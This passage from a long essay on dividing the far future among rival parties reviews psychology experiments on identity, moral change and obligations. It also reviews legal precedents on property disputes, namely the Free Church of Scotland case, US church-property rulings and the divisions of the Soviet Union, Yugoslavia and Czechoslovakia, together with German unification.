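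*Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* (De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues, 2018) answers Starmans and Bloom by reversing the change in Bob's character. A Bob who starts out kicking dogs and becomes kind and generous changes just as much as the original Bob did. Yet people consistently say that he is still the same person, so dissimilarity can't be the whole explanation. De Freitas and colleagues think people believe that everyone has a good essence, which Bob would express more fully by improving and lose by turning cruel.

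Starmans and Bloom replied, in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, that the answer is plainly no. They accept that improving seems to change a person less than getting worse does, because it seems to bring out something that was already there. But they think people believe that the same person survives either change. Somebody who says "I'm just not myself today" doesn't mean that they have ceased to exist. If surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body, the patient would get a new name and a new legal identity, but nobody proposes this for people who turn nasty.

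Starmans and Bloom are probably right about what most participants mean, since taking their answers literally would attribute a very strange belief to many people. For a division of the future, though, participants' words matter less than what they think should happen to claims and duties, which experimenters can ask about directly.

### Whether the change was for the better

Kevin Tobia reported in 2015 that moral improvement threatens a person's perceived identity less than moral decline does. One proposed explanation is that good changes seem truer to the person. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two studies from 2014 with a larger sample of 803 Americans. Participants again thought that morally good changes reflected the true self better than bad ones, but the effect was smaller. When people had to choose between two answers, whether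 the change was good or bad accounted for about 20% of the variation, compared with 39% in the original. Strohminger and colleagues (2017) write that people in different cultures think of the true self as good.

According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, moral change, whether for better or worse, disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does. The effect is weaker or absent in people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy.

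*Normative judgments and individual essence* (De Freitas, Tobia and two colleagues, 2017) reports one of the few experiments on a group. Participants more readily judged that an imaginary nation was still the same nation when it became more egalitarian than when it became more discriminatory. The size of the difference depended on their own moral beliefs. This matters for a division because the parties disagree about what counts as improvement.

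Suppose that B's members come to share many of A's values. A's members would think B had improved and would readily recognise it as B. C's members, looking at the same history, might think B had been corrupted and doubt that it still existed. Each party would also tend to deny that a neighbour was still the same party if it had moved away from their own values, and might gain resources by denying it. If an agreement let the other parties vote on whether B was still the same party, their votes would mostly depend on whether they liked how it had changed.

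### Debts after a change of character

In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (2023), Protzko, Tobia and colleagues asked about duties as well as identity. In their first study, 289 Americans read about J, a fundamentally good person who takes out a $10,000 bank loan and then gets a speeding ticket. Construction equipment later falls on J's head, and surgeons replace the damaged brain tissue. In one version J forgets how to swim, and in the other J loses all moral conscience.

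Participants saw a much bigger change in the J who had lost a conscience than in the J who couldn't swim. The odds of an answer closer to "completely the same person" were about 16 times lower for the J without a conscience. Yet 87% of participants thought J still had to repay the loan and 92% thought J still had to pay the fine, and neither figure depended on which faculty J had lost. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, but this made no significant difference to the results.

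This is fairly strong evidence that people can call someone a different person without cancelling their debts. Similarly, B's successors could not expect much sympathy for rejecting the ban on simulated minds on the ground that they were no longer the B that had accepted it. However, the stakes were low, and J had already received the money. B's successors might get more sympathy if the ban were a heavy burden on them and the founders had enjoyed all the benefits.

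The first study's result could mean that participants thought J was really the same person, or that they thought a debt stays with the body, whoever is inside it. To test these explanations, Protzko and colleagues gave 300 Americans a story in which surgeons swap the brains of two women, Jane and Anne. Before the operation, Jane owed $2,000 as a loan, a promise to charity or a tax penalty. Participants decided how much the bank should take from each woman's account. The kind of debt made no significant difference. Of the 257 people who thought somebody still had to pay, 129 (50%) took all the money from the account that had belonged to Jane, whose body now held Anne's brain. Another 53 (21%) took it all from Anne's account, and the rest divided it.

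The wording may have exaggerated support for the body. Jane had opened the first account, so a participant who thought Jane now lived in Anne's body could still have wanted the bank to use Jane's old money. Protzko and colleagues then ran a larger version with 1,500 adults chosen to resemble the US population. In this story, John has cheated on his taxes, and surgeons swap his brain with Adam's. The researchers asked about two penalties and two benefits, and analysed the answers of the 77% who understood that John's memories would move with his brain.

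| Question | Wholly to John's brain in Adam's body | Wholly to John's body with Adam's brain | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fine? | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| Who goes to prison? | 41% | 11% | 48% |
| Who drives the car? | 25% | 13% | 62% |
| Who sleeps with the spouse? | 26% | 21% | 53% |

No answer won a majority on any question. Many people divided a penalty or a benefit between the two men, which is odd if exactly one of them is John. A third study, with another 1,500 adults, found patterns in these differences. People who believed that things and people have hidden essences were more likely to assign a fine to the body. The best-educated participants were the most likely to assign a gym membership to the mind. Calling the operation a "body swap" instead of a "brain swap" had no consistent effect.

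Professionals who deal with debts for a living might have been expected to follow the mind too, since they tend to be well educated.

Protzko and colleagues asked 679 lay people and 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers who should pay the fine and who should fulfil a contract that John had signed to work 40 hours a week. In both groups, some people assigned the duty to John's body, some to his mind, and some divided it. But the professionals were more likely than lay people to choose John's body for both the fine and the contract, even though the brain that had agreed to the job was now in Adam's body. When asked where John was after the operation, 40% of professionals and 32% of lay people chose the room containing his body.

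Protzko and colleagues suggest that professionals prefer a marker they can check from outside. An enforcer would have the same reason to identify B by its membership lists, offices or territory rather than investigate what anyone believed. A rough counterpart to the brain swap would be a case where the believers who signed for B left to found a new organisation, while newcomers took over B's offices and archives. If people judged this case as they judged John and Adam, they would disagree widely about who held the 30%, and many would want to divide it.

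### Duties owed to a changed person

Everett and colleagues asked what people owe to someone who has changed. Each of the 290 Americans in their first study named a person close to them, such as a parent, partner or friend. They then read a story in which a mad scientist kidnaps this person and swaps their brain with a stranger's. Depending on the version, both patients are then psychologically unchanged, have lost all their memories, or have lost their moral consciences. Both will die without an injection, and there is only enough for one. In a second study, 288 people decided instead whether to take one of the patients home and give up work to care for them.

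| What both patients lost | Save the patient with the loved one's brain | Save neither | Care for the patient with the loved one's brain | Care for neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 7% | 76% | 16% |
| Memories | 86% | 5% | 61% | 28% |
| Conscience | 67% | 23% | 63% | 32% |

In the first study, losing a conscience weakened both perceived identity and the sense of duty. People also thought it less wrong to sacrifice the patient with their loved one's brain if that patient had lost their conscience than if nothing had changed. In the second, losing either a conscience or memories didn't affect ratings of identity, but both losses weakened the duty to give care by about the same amount. Everett and colleagues couldn't explain why the effect on identity had disappeared, since the instructions were almost the same.

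The researchers had reasoned that if participants were thinking only about similarity, their duties to the patient would stay the same. This doesn't follow. People may owe a friend care partly because of how the friend treats them, and the patients without a conscience no longer cared about anyone they used to love. A participant could believe that the patient was still their brother but had forfeited some of his claim on them.

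The same point explains most of the apparent conflict with Protzko and colleagues, whose participants held J to the loan however much J had changed. The bank's claim came from having lent the money, which J's character didn't affect. A loved one's claim comes from a relationship, and participants expected the loss of a conscience to damage it. Letting J off would also have made the bank pay for J's misfortune. The experiments measured different things too. Participants answered only yes or no about J's debt, while Everett and colleagues offered a second patient and the option of saving neither. Even in the studies by Everett and colleagues, most people stood by the loved one who had lost a conscience.

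A share of the future could resemble either kind of claim. If B received 30% in exchange for leaving the rest alone, B is like a creditor, and its neighbours' duty to respect the share should survive a change in B's character. If A and C gave B some of that 30% because they admired what B stood for, they might feel released from that duty once B stood for something else. An agreement that records what each party gave up would therefore help the parties' successors tell which kind of claim a share is.

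Tobia found in 2016 that people sometimes take away a right that has nothing to do with affection. As Earp and colleagues describe it, a man joins a research study, then has an accident that leaves him morally better or worse. Participants tended to grant his request to have his data destroyed if he had improved and to refuse it if he had deteriorated. Dranseika and colleagues repeated the study in several countries in 2021 and included lawyers. The direction of the change also influenced the lawyers, but they were more likely than lay people to treat the man as the same person and to protect his right after he had become worse.

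Together with the loan case, this is nearly the opposite of what Parfit's remarks on promises suggested, which was that later selves might keep their entitlements and escape their obligations. If a successor's neighbours thought it wicked, they could insist on every promise its founders had made while doubting its right to the galaxies. Lawyers might protect the successor somewhat better than public opinion would.

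### Earlier wishes against later ones

The dispute over advance directives was about whether a patient's earlier wishes should prevail over later ones, and lay people mostly side with the later patient. In one experiment that Earp and colleagues describe, a woman with late-stage dementia had signed a directive refusing treatment. She now seems happy and has an illness that doctors could easily cure. Almost all the participants who thought she was still her true self wanted the doctors to ignore the directive. This result fits poorly with the view that a directive has authority because the patient is the same person who signed it.

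In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues tested whether people decide differently for themselves than for others. Their 1,445 American participants considered a future in which they, their best friend or a stranger had Alzheimer's disease and a second, fatal illness. In this future, the patient wanted the opposite of what they had wanted while their mind was sound.

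| Whose future | Followed a later wish for treatment | Followed a later wish to refuse treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's | 78% | 64% |
| A best friend's | 77% | 63% |
| The participant's own | 59% | 54% |

Most people followed the later wish in every case, but they gave their own earlier wishes more weight than they gave other people's. About half thought they would still be their true selves, while 59% to 75% thought so of a friend or stranger. Toomey and colleagues suggest that people know their present selves well enough to notice what dementia would take away, but assume that someone else's true self is still there.

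Founders who write a clause for their own successors are in the first-person position, while an enforcer or neighbour is in the third-person position. If the pattern carries over, B's founders would overestimate how faithfully others would uphold their pleasure clause. Outsiders might well let B's successors drop it, particularly if the successors seemed content with their new values.

Toomey and colleagues described patients who wanted treatment as generally happy and patients who refused it as generally depressed, so some participants may have been responding to how the patient's life was going rather than to the patient's authority to change their mind. The earlier wish was also only something the patient had said, because the researchers left out any written directive so that legal duties would not affect the answers. A division of the future would be in writing, and the other parties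 would have relied on it.

### From patients to parties

Almost everyone in these stories is an individual whose mind changes because of an accident, an operation or a disease. The imaginary nation is an exception, but that experiment tested whether participants thought it was the same nation, not whether they thought it still owed its debts or owned its land. A party to a division of the future would change over many generations, so its later members would mostly be people who had not signed the agreement. Participants who hold J to a loan J took out last Monday might not hold J's distant descendants to it.

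Losing a conscience is also very different from reaching new moral conclusions. J can no longer care about right and wrong, while B's successors may care more than the founders did and have spent a thousand years thinking about it. People might see such a change as growth that poses little threat to identity, or they might equally see it as a choice and expect those who made it to keep their promises. An experiment could separate these possibilities by telling one group about a sect that abandons its doctrine after long debate and another about a sect that abandons it under threat, then asking both groups about an inheritance and a promise. The results would bear on the idealised-values rule, which treats the two changes differently.

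Even a perfect experiment would not show whether people's judgments are right. Earp and colleagues argue that consistent judgments deserve some weight unless there is reason to discount them. One such reason is that a judgment comes from an unreliable source. The tendency to recognise a changed party only when it has moved towards one's own values may well be such a source, because it would lead A and C to opposite verdicts on the same facts. Where lay people and lawyers disagree, as they did about the research data, Earp and colleagues suggest adjusting either view in light of the other and of wider principles. If reasonable disagreement remains, they would sometimes let the people affected choose their own rule.

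Even signatories who think these judgments are mistaken have a practical reason to pay attention to them, because people may refuse to enforce a rule they find absurd. But nearly all the evidence comes from Americans in the early twenty-first century, and the people who enforce the agreement in ten thousand years may judge these questions differently.

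## Legal cases: churches that changed doctrine and states that divided or merged

Judges have had to decide many times who should own a group's property after the group has changed its beliefs, usually because a church had split. None of the experimenters asked this question. Governments have faced related disputes over gold, embassies and seats at the United Nations when states divided or merged.

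### The Free Church of Scotland

The Free Church of Scotland began in 1843, when a large group left the established Church of Scotland over the right of lay patrons, often landowners, to choose parish ministers. Cranmer's *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review* describes two of the founders' convictions that later mattered in court. They accepted the Westminster Confession, a Calvinist statement of faith from 1646, which teaches that God has predestined some people to everlasting life and others to everlasting death. They also held what they called the Establishment Principle, that the state should support the true church. Thomas Chalmers told their first General Assembly that they were leaving a corrupted church establishment but "would rejoice in returning to a pure one." The church sent his speech to potential donors.

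By the 1890s most of the Free Church's leaders wanted to unite with the United Presbyterian Church, which was more liberal and had always opposed state support for religion. To make a union easier, the Free Church passed a Declaratory Act in 1892. The Act denied that the church taught "the foreordination of men to death irrespective of their own sin". It also let members differ over any part of the Confession that did not belong to the substance of the faith, and left the church to decide which parts those were. The leaders put the Act to the regional presbyteries, as the Barrier Act of 1697 required, and the Assembly confirmed it in 1893. Donald Macfarlane, the minister of Raasay, left with two others and founded the Free Presbyterian Church. Many other opponents stayed.

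In 1900 the Free Church's General Assembly approved the union by 643 votes to 27, according to The Spectator's *The Decision Against the United Free Church of Scotland* (1904). When the minority returned to the assembly hall the next day to carry on as the Free Church, they found the gates locked and guarded. That December they sued for all the property the church had owned before the union, including central funds of well over a million pounds.

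The minority lost twice in the Scottish courts and appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court for such cases. One of the six judges died before they decided. According to rumour, his vote would have produced a tie, which would have left the property with the majority, though Cranmer calls this pure speculation. Seven judges then heard the appeal again, and in August 1904 they ruled five to two for the minority, giving all the property to the side with 4% of the votes in the Assembly.

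### Whether a church can change its beliefs and keep its money

Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, treated the case as one about trusts, in which some people hold property for a purpose that others have set. He said that the court had to find out what the donors had given their money for, not whether predestination was true. Anybody may change their religion, but when people subscribe money for a particular object and leave it behind, "their successors have no right to change the object endowed." The Free Church had raised its money as a church that believed in the Confession and in state support, so the money belonged to those who still believed in both.

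This fixed-values rule rested partly on a view about identity. Halsbury held that the identity of a church "must consist in the unity of its doctrines." The Free Presbyterian Church of Scotland quoted this with approval and went further, arguing that the Free Church had lost its identity when it passed the Declaratory Act. If so, the minority that won in 1904 had spent seven years inside a church that was no longer the Free Church, and Macfarlane's followers had the better claim. Under a fixed-values rule, a smaller and stricter group can always challenge the winners.

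The majority's lawyers argued that the General Assembly had the power to change doctrine and had followed the Barrier Act. Lord Davey replied that this was "a procedure Act, and not an enabling Act", which regulated the Assembly's powers without adding to them. Lord Alverstone accepted that the Assembly could make some changes, but not that it could destroy the church's fundamental principles. The same objection could apply to B's successors, since proof that B's trustees had followed the proper procedure in voting to give up pleasure would not show that they had the power to do so.

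Halsbury also objected to the kind of union the churches had made. They still disagreed about state support, but had agreed to let their members differ and to word their creed loosely enough for everybody to accept it. He contrasted this with two bodies "in complete harmony as to their doctrine" that decide to share their funds. By this standard, merging parties put their property at risk if they compromise, but may not if they come to hold the same view, provided it is still the founders' view.

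Lord Macnaghten, who dissented, asked whether the Free Church had been "a dead branch and not a living Church". His argument was about what the founders had wanted. They called the Confession a subordinate standard because they placed Scripture above it, so a church that held to the Confession whatever happened could lose touch with what the Confession was supposed to express. B would be in the same position if its founding values required their own revision. Macnaghten's argument is close to the idealised-values rule, but he did not suggest that judges should work out what Scripture really requires. The founders had claimed the spiritual independence of the old national church, and he concluded that their General Assembly had authority over doctrine, so in practice he would have applied the succession rule.

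Macnaghten mocked his colleagues for treating Chalmers's speech as a prospectus and the church as "a joint stock concern". His objection was reasonable, because people give to a church for many reasons and over many years. Someone who gave in 1895, after the Declaratory Act, may well have liked the direction the church was taking. The objection applies less to a division of the future, which is a bargain over resources on stated terms.

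Lord Lindley, the other dissenter, relied on a model trust deed that the Free Church had adopted for its buildings in 1851. The deed placed the trustees under the direction of the General Assembly and mentioned other bodies of Christians with which the church might one day "associate". Lindley took this to mean that the founders had foreseen unions. Alverstone thought it absurd that a mere union could transfer the funds to a body that rejected the church's fundamental principles. The two judges would have had much less to argue about if the deed had said whether a partner could hold different principles. An agreement to divide the future could easily leave a similar gap by permitting mergers without saying how far the merged party's values may differ from the original ones.

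Lawyers have continued to disagree about the result. Christopher Johnston, the Church of Scotland's chief legal adviser at the time, argued that churches must be free to develop their doctrine and can't simply be tied to their trust deeds. Francis Lyall thinks the Lords decided correctly, and Cranmer agrees, because the founders had been so explicit. The Spectator called the decision good law and bad policy, since it fined a church for "presuming to think". It also pointed out that the size of the minority made no difference, so if all but two or three of the victors agreed to a compromise, those two or three would be the true Free Church and could keep the funds.

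### How Parliament divided the property

About thirty congregations now owned the endowments, colleges and missions of a national church. The government appointed a Royal Commission, which reported in April 1905 that the Free Church could not adequately carry out all the trusts. It did not recommend overturning the judgment. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, one MP read out the Commission's warning that reversing a final decision of the courts would do more harm than any harsh result in a particular case. So Parliament let the ruling stand and treated the problem as administrative. The Free Church had more property than it could use for the proper purposes, and somebody else would have to look after the rest. Another MP, Thomas Shaw, thought this deference unnecessary. He said he would have campaigned to repeal the judgment if he had not found another remedy.

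The UK Parliament's *Churches (Scotland) Act, 1905* required five commissioners to divide the property in whatever way they considered "fair and equitable". They had to leave the Free Church enough to train its students, pay the ministers of its congregations, support widows and orphans, and run itself. No court could review what they did.

The Act was more precise about the property of local congregations. A congregation's property normally went to the Free Church if at least a third of the qualifying people had joined that side. To qualify, a person had to have belonged to the congregation on 30 October 1900, just before the union, and still live in the district and belong to one of the two churches. If 240 people qualified, 80 of them could take the building from the other 160. Because the list went back to 1900, neither side could win a building by recruiting newcomers. In a division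 of the future, a fixed list would likewise stop a party from gaining by copying its members.

Local property therefore went with the members, roughly as the membership rule would require, though the Act favoured the smaller side and gave one side the whole building. The central funds were divided by need and ability to use them, and neither is a criterion in any of the four rules. Ability would be a poor basis for dividing galaxies, because even a very small group might have it. Thirty congregations could not run a national church, but thirty people with capable AI systems might easily run 30% of the universe exactly as B's founders wished, and could then truthfully say that they were carrying out the trust in full.

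The settlement also depended on a legislature that both churches obeyed. Parliament changed most of the effects of the Lords' decision about a year later. If A, B and C build an enforcer that can only carry out the agreement as written, nobody will be able to correct a result that almost everyone thinks unjust.

### Writing in the power to change

The Spectator advised the losing side to add a clause to its constitution allowing the General Assembly to modify its creed. It reported that Halsbury had said such a clause would protect a church completely.

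The Church of Scotland also wanted protection, because its ministers had come to regard signing the Confession as a sign of general assent, while Halsbury had read the document literally. Johnston doubted that anybody south of the Grampian mountains still believed in predestination as Halsbury understood it. Ministers were therefore signing an old creed that they no longer held. The 1905 Act let the Church of Scotland choose its own wording for the ministers' declaration. One MP complained that a majority of one might use this power to make it hard for a minority to remain in the church of their fathers.

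Three other churches, all Methodist, went to Parliament before they united in 1932. They united under an Act of 1929, which fixed their doctrinal standards in a Deed of Union that only Parliament could change. By the 1970s the Methodist Conference wanted control of doctrine itself, and it had to obtain another Act, in 1976, to get it. Drafters may decide to withhold the power to change doctrine even when they know it matters.

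Unions also began to provide for people who refused to join. When most of the United Free Church entered the Church of Scotland in 1929, the terms let congregations that objected carry on separately. An Act of 2000 that united the United Reformed Church with Scottish Congregationalists left out the congregations that preferred to remain separate. A minority that can stay out of a union has less reason to claim the whole church's property.

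Even when a power is written down, its scope can be unclear. In 1969 a panel proposed that the Church of Scotland treat the Westminster Confession as a historic statement and replace it with a new declaration. The church's lawyer thought an Act of 1921 had given it the power to do this, but a lawyer advising the opponents disagreed. The church rejected the proposal in 1974 without any court having decided who was right. B's founders could avoid the same argument by stating whether the power to revise B's values covers the belief that pleasure is the only good.

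### A split in which both sides kept the faith

The Free Church divided again in 2000. Some members had long complained that Donald Macleod, a professor at its college, was too liberal. He was tried for indecent assault in 1996 and acquitted, but the quarrel over how the church had handled the matter continued. In January 2000 the church suspended ministers who had joined an association of his opponents. Twenty-two ministers withdrew and founded the Free Church of Scotland (Continuing). They later sued for the church's assets, which, according to WWRN's *Judge throws out breakaway group's bid to strip Free Church of millions*, included pension funds, shares, offices and the college.

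Gau's *Recent Ecclesiastical Cases* reports Lady Paton's judgment of March 2005. The ministers argued that the Free Church had abandoned a fundamental principle, a right of continued protest. Lady Paton found that this was not a fundamental principle and that, even if it were, the church had respected it. The church had therefore kept to its founding tenets and was entitled to its property. She found that the ministers had also kept to those tenets, so they had not forfeited their claim through a change of belief. She declined to rule on whether they should have a portion of the property, because at least some of them had broken the church's discipline.

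Halsbury's test doesn't settle which of two groups should get the property when both hold the founders' beliefs. The people who stayed under the church's government kept it, as they would under the succession rule. The test wouldn't decide between B's branches either. One prefers calm and the other ecstasy, but neither has abandoned the founders' belief that pleasure is the only good.

In a 1998 case about a divided Hindu sect, the English Court of Appeal held instead that a court could use its powers under charity law to divide the assets between separate trusts for the two factions. This spares judges from identifying the true believers, but they still have to decide how much each faction gets.

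### American rules about church property

Halsbury thought that a church could change its fundamental doctrines and keep its property only if its founders had given it that power. American courts have mostly presumed the opposite. In *Watson v. Jones* (1872), the U.S. Supreme Court held in effect that a church could change its doctrines and keep its property unless the donors had forbidden it.

The dispute concerned the Walnut Street Presbyterian Church in Louisville, Kentucky, which had split over slavery. The national church's General Assembly had supported the Union in the Civil War, and in 1865 it told those who had aided the Confederacy or defended slavery on religious grounds to repent. The Assembly's opponents in Louisville argued that it had departed from the church's constitution by meddling in politics, and that the building should go to those who still followed the church's original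 principles.

Justice Miller rejected this as a general test. He accepted that a donor may expressly dedicate a building to a doctrine. If a man builds a chapel for believers in the Trinity, no majority of the congregation may hand it over to Unitarians. If the donor set no such condition, an independent congregation's property stays with the majority, or with whoever governs the congregation under its own rules. A congregation that belongs to a larger church is bound by the decisions of that church's highest body, and the courts must accept them. The Assembly had recognised the antislavery group, so that group won.

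Miller seems almost to have foreseen the Free Church case. If courts looked into members' opinions, he wrote, "a very small minority" might turn out to be the only faithful followers of the founders. He argued that courts should leave doctrine to church bodies because people who join a church consent to its government, and because judges know less about its teaching than its own tribunals do. Both reasons would help B's trustees in a dispute with B's dissenters. They help less against A and C, who never joined B and never agreed to let it alone judge whether it had kept to the agreement.

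Georgia's courts nevertheless kept a test much like Halsbury's, which the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Presbyterian Church v. Hull Church* (1969). Two Savannah congregations had left the national church in 1966, complaining that it had ordained women, made pronouncements about the Vietnam War and supported an end to Bible reading in public schools. A jury decided that the church had substantially abandoned its original doctrines, and the congregations kept their buildings. The Supreme Court reversed this because the test required civil courts to decide whether doctrine had changed and how much the changed doctrine mattered to the religion. The First Amendment, which protects religious freedom, does not allow them to decide either question.

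That constitutional bar applies only in the United States, but an enforcer anywhere would face the same practical difficulty. It could probably tell that B had changed its mind about something, but it would find it harder to tell whether B's core values had changed, because B's factions would disagree about that.

Justice Harlan agreed with the decision but added that courts could still enforce a clear condition that they can apply without understanding theology. For example, if a donor gives money on condition that a church never ordains a woman, and the church does, the money goes back to the donor, not to the members who opposed the change. Galaxies have no donor, so a similar clause in a division might send B's share to A and C, who would then have good reason to look for a breach.

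In *Jones v. Wolf* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to decide church property disputes by "neutral principles of law". Under this method, a court reads the deeds, the charter, the state's property law and the church's constitution as ordinary legal documents and ignores doctrine. At the Vineville Presbyterian Church in Macon, Georgia, 164 members had voted to leave the national church and 94 had voted to stay. The national church declared the 94 to be the true congregation. Georgia's courts found that the local congregation owned the property and awarded it to the majority. The Supreme Court approved the method by five votes to four, but sent the case back because Georgia's courts had not explained why the majority represented the congregation. It would accept a presumption that the majority did, as long as evidence could overturn it.

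The four dissenters wanted courts to defer to the church's own authorities. The majority answered that churches could easily choose that result by writing it into their documents before any dispute arose.

Suppose B is organised like a church, and its highest council and 96% of its members switch from valuing pleasure to valuing knowledge. The remaining 4% refuse.

| Approach | The agreement gives 30% "to B" and says no more | The agreement says the 30% must serve pleasure | Nearest rule where the agreement says no more |
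|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords in 1904 | The 4%, if belief in pleasure united the founders | The 4% | Fixed-values |
| *Watson v. Jones* | The 96%, because the council supports them | The 4% | Succession |
| *Jones v. Wolf* | The 96%, unless B's documents point to somebody else | The 4%, if a court can apply the clause without interpreting B's creed | Succession |
| Act of 1905 | Both groups, as commissioners think fair | Both groups, as commissioners think fair | Membership, roughly |

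The courts differ mainly over how to interpret an agreement that doesn't say what happens when a party changes. All three would try to enforce a sufficiently clear clause, so the signatories can do more than the judges to settle the matter.

Clear drafting has not always been enough, however. In 1979 the Episcopal Church responded to *Jones v. Wolf* with a rule that its parishes hold their property in trust for the wider church. After 2003, when the church made an openly gay man a bishop, many conservative parishes and dioceses left and tried to keep their buildings. Many of the deeds were in the parishes' names, and state courts disagreed about whether a rule written by the wider church could change what the parishes owned. Some gave the rule great weight and others ignored it. A clause about B's successors would be safer if every party that might later dispute it had signed it.

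### Continuing a state and succeeding to it

When a state breaks up, one of the pieces may claim to be the old state with less territory. If other states accept the claim, that piece keeps the old state's treaties, debts and seats in international organisations, because in law it is the same state. The other pieces are new states, which international lawyers call successors. A successor may take over some of the old state's property and obligations, but it has to apply for its own seats.

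Russia made the stronger claim in 1991. At a meeting in Alma-Ata that December, the leaders of the other republics in the new Commonwealth of Independent States supported Russia taking over the Soviet seat at the United Nations, including the permanent place on the Security Council. President Yeltsin informed the UN, no member formally objected, and Russia took the seat without applying for membership. It also offered to pay all the Soviet Union's foreign debts if the other republics gave up their claims to Soviet assets abroad, and most of them accepted.

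Russia had about half of the Soviet Union's people and three quarters of its land, so Nozick would probably have called it the closest continuer. But it continued little of the Soviet Union's values. The Soviet Union had existed to build communism, and Yeltsin had just banned the Communist Party. Still, nobody argued that the Soviet seat at the UN belonged to the remaining communists.

Serbia and Montenegro tried to do the same for Yugoslavia after the other four republics left, but failed. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 777* (1992) declared that the old Yugoslavia "has ceased to exist" and that Serbia and Montenegro could not continue its membership automatically. The UN General Assembly's *Recommendation of the Security Council of 19 September 1992* (1992) adopted the same position. According to course materials from TU Dresden, a five-member arbitration commission set up by European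 governments found that Yugoslavia had dissolved completely and that none of the new states could claim to be its sole successor. Serbia and Montenegro maintained their claim until 2000, then applied as a new member and were admitted.

The two claims differed more in how other states received them than in the claimants' share of the former state, though Serbia and Montenegro had only about 44% of Yugoslavia's people and 40% of its land. Most of the other Soviet republics supported Russia, and few governments wanted to reopen the question of who sat on the Security Council or controlled the nuclear weapons. The other Yugoslav republics opposed Serbia and Montenegro, which were under UN sanctions for their part in the war in Bosnia. If B's neighbours had to decide which branch was the original B, convenience and dislike of one branch might likewise influence them.

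### How states have divided what they owned

Czechoslovakia avoided a dispute over continuity because its parliament ended the federation at the close of 1992 and both republics began as new states. Each republic received the federal land and buildings on its territory. They divided most of the other federal property two to one in favour of the Czechs, who had about 10 million people to Slovakia's 5 million. This resembles the membership rule for dividing B's share, except that each republic held its portion as a state and people who later moved between them took none of it with them. The republics had also agreed that neither would use the federation's symbols, but the Czech Republic kept the flag.

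Yugoslavia's successors took ten years to reach a settlement. The Yugoslavia Peace Conference Arbitration Commission had told them in *Opinion No. 9* to settle matters equitably by agreement, and in *Opinion No. 14* (1993) it held that land and buildings should pass to the state where they stood. Because the republics had become independent at different times, the commission also had to date each succession, and it chose the day on which each republic became a state. Shaw, an international lawyer, notes that the date affected the value of assets and debts. Branches of a party that separated over several centuries would need a similar rule, or they would argue over which galaxies B had owned at the time of the split.

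The United Nations' *Agreement on Succession Issues* (2001) describes Yugoslavia's five successor states as equal but gives them unequal portions. It uses one set of percentages for the gold, reserves and shares that Yugoslavia had kept at the Bank for International Settlements, and another for embassies and consulates.

| State | Assets at the Bank for International Settlements (%) | Embassies and consulates, by value (%) |
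|---|---|---|
| Serbia and Montenegro | 36.52 | 39.5 |
| Croatia | 28.49 | 23.5 |
| Slovenia | 16.39 | 14 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 13.20 | 15 |
| Macedonia | 5.40 | 8 |

The percentages for the bank assets follow a formula that the International Monetary Fund had used in 1992, which took account of the republics' economies as well as their populations. Slovenia had about 8% of Yugoslavia's people and received twice that share. The agreement states that Bosnia and Macedonia are getting more of the embassies than this formula would give them. Land and buildings inside the old federation stayed with the state where they stood, without valuation or compensation, so nobody calculated what each state received in total. Works of art and manuscripts of great importance to a state's heritage went back to it if they had come from its territory.

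None of the four rules produces these figures. The membership rule comes nearest, because each republic's people kept a part of what they had owned together, but the percentages also reflect economic weight and bargaining. Percentages alone could not settle who got the embassies, since a state can't easily use 15% of a building. Each state first chose one property. Bosnia took the embassy in London, Slovenia the one in Washington and Croatia the one in Paris. Branches of B might also care which galaxies they got, and choosing in turn would be easier than agreeing on what every galaxy was worth.

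### German unification

East Germany joined West Germany on 3 October 1990. Legally, this was closer to an absorption than a merger of equals, because West Germany continued with more land and people while East Germany ceased to exist. East Germany's elected parliament had voted to join under an article of the West German constitution, so both states reached the result by their own procedures, as the succession rule requires. West Germany took over East Germany's property and debts, much as A's and C's shares would add up if they merged. The two states had each had a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the united Germany had only one.

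The German unification treaty handled the two states' promises differently. West Germany's treaties remained in force and mostly extended to the east. The united country was to discuss East Germany's treaties with the other governments concerned before deciding whether to keep, change or end them, and most lapsed. If A absorbed C on these terms, B would want to know in advance what would happen to C's promise not to send armed probes into B's region.

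In a separate treaty, the four powers that had occupied Germany after the Second World War accepted unification. In return, the two German states confirmed the border with Poland, renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and limited the united country's forces to 370,000 troops. The four powers did not ask for a share of East Germany's wealth. B could likewise respond to a merger of A and C by asking for limits on weapons instead of more galaxies.

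### Beliefs, territory and possession

No Yugoslav group claimed the federation's gold by arguing, as the Free Church's minority had about church property, that it alone still believed in the founders' ideals. A state's claim to its territory doesn't normally depend on its official beliefs, so the claim survives when they change. State succession is therefore good evidence about how to divide property after a split, but poor evidence about whether a share granted to a value system should survive the loss of those values. The church cases are closer to that question, but they covered only a few decades. In 1904 the judges could read, in their own language, what Chalmers had said 61 years earlier, and they still disagreed about what it committed his successors to.

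In all these disputes, an outside party could also enforce the outcome. The Scottish majority gave up a fortune because a court ordered them to. The Yugoslav gold was in a Swiss bank, where no republic could seize it, so each had a reason to reach an agreement. Possession mattered where no outsider controlled the property. The list of buildings attached to the 2001 agreement records that Slovenia already possessed a consulate in the Austrian city of Klagenfurt, and Croatia the ambassador's residence in Vienna. Galaxies that a party had settled thousands of years earlier would be more like the consulate than the gold.
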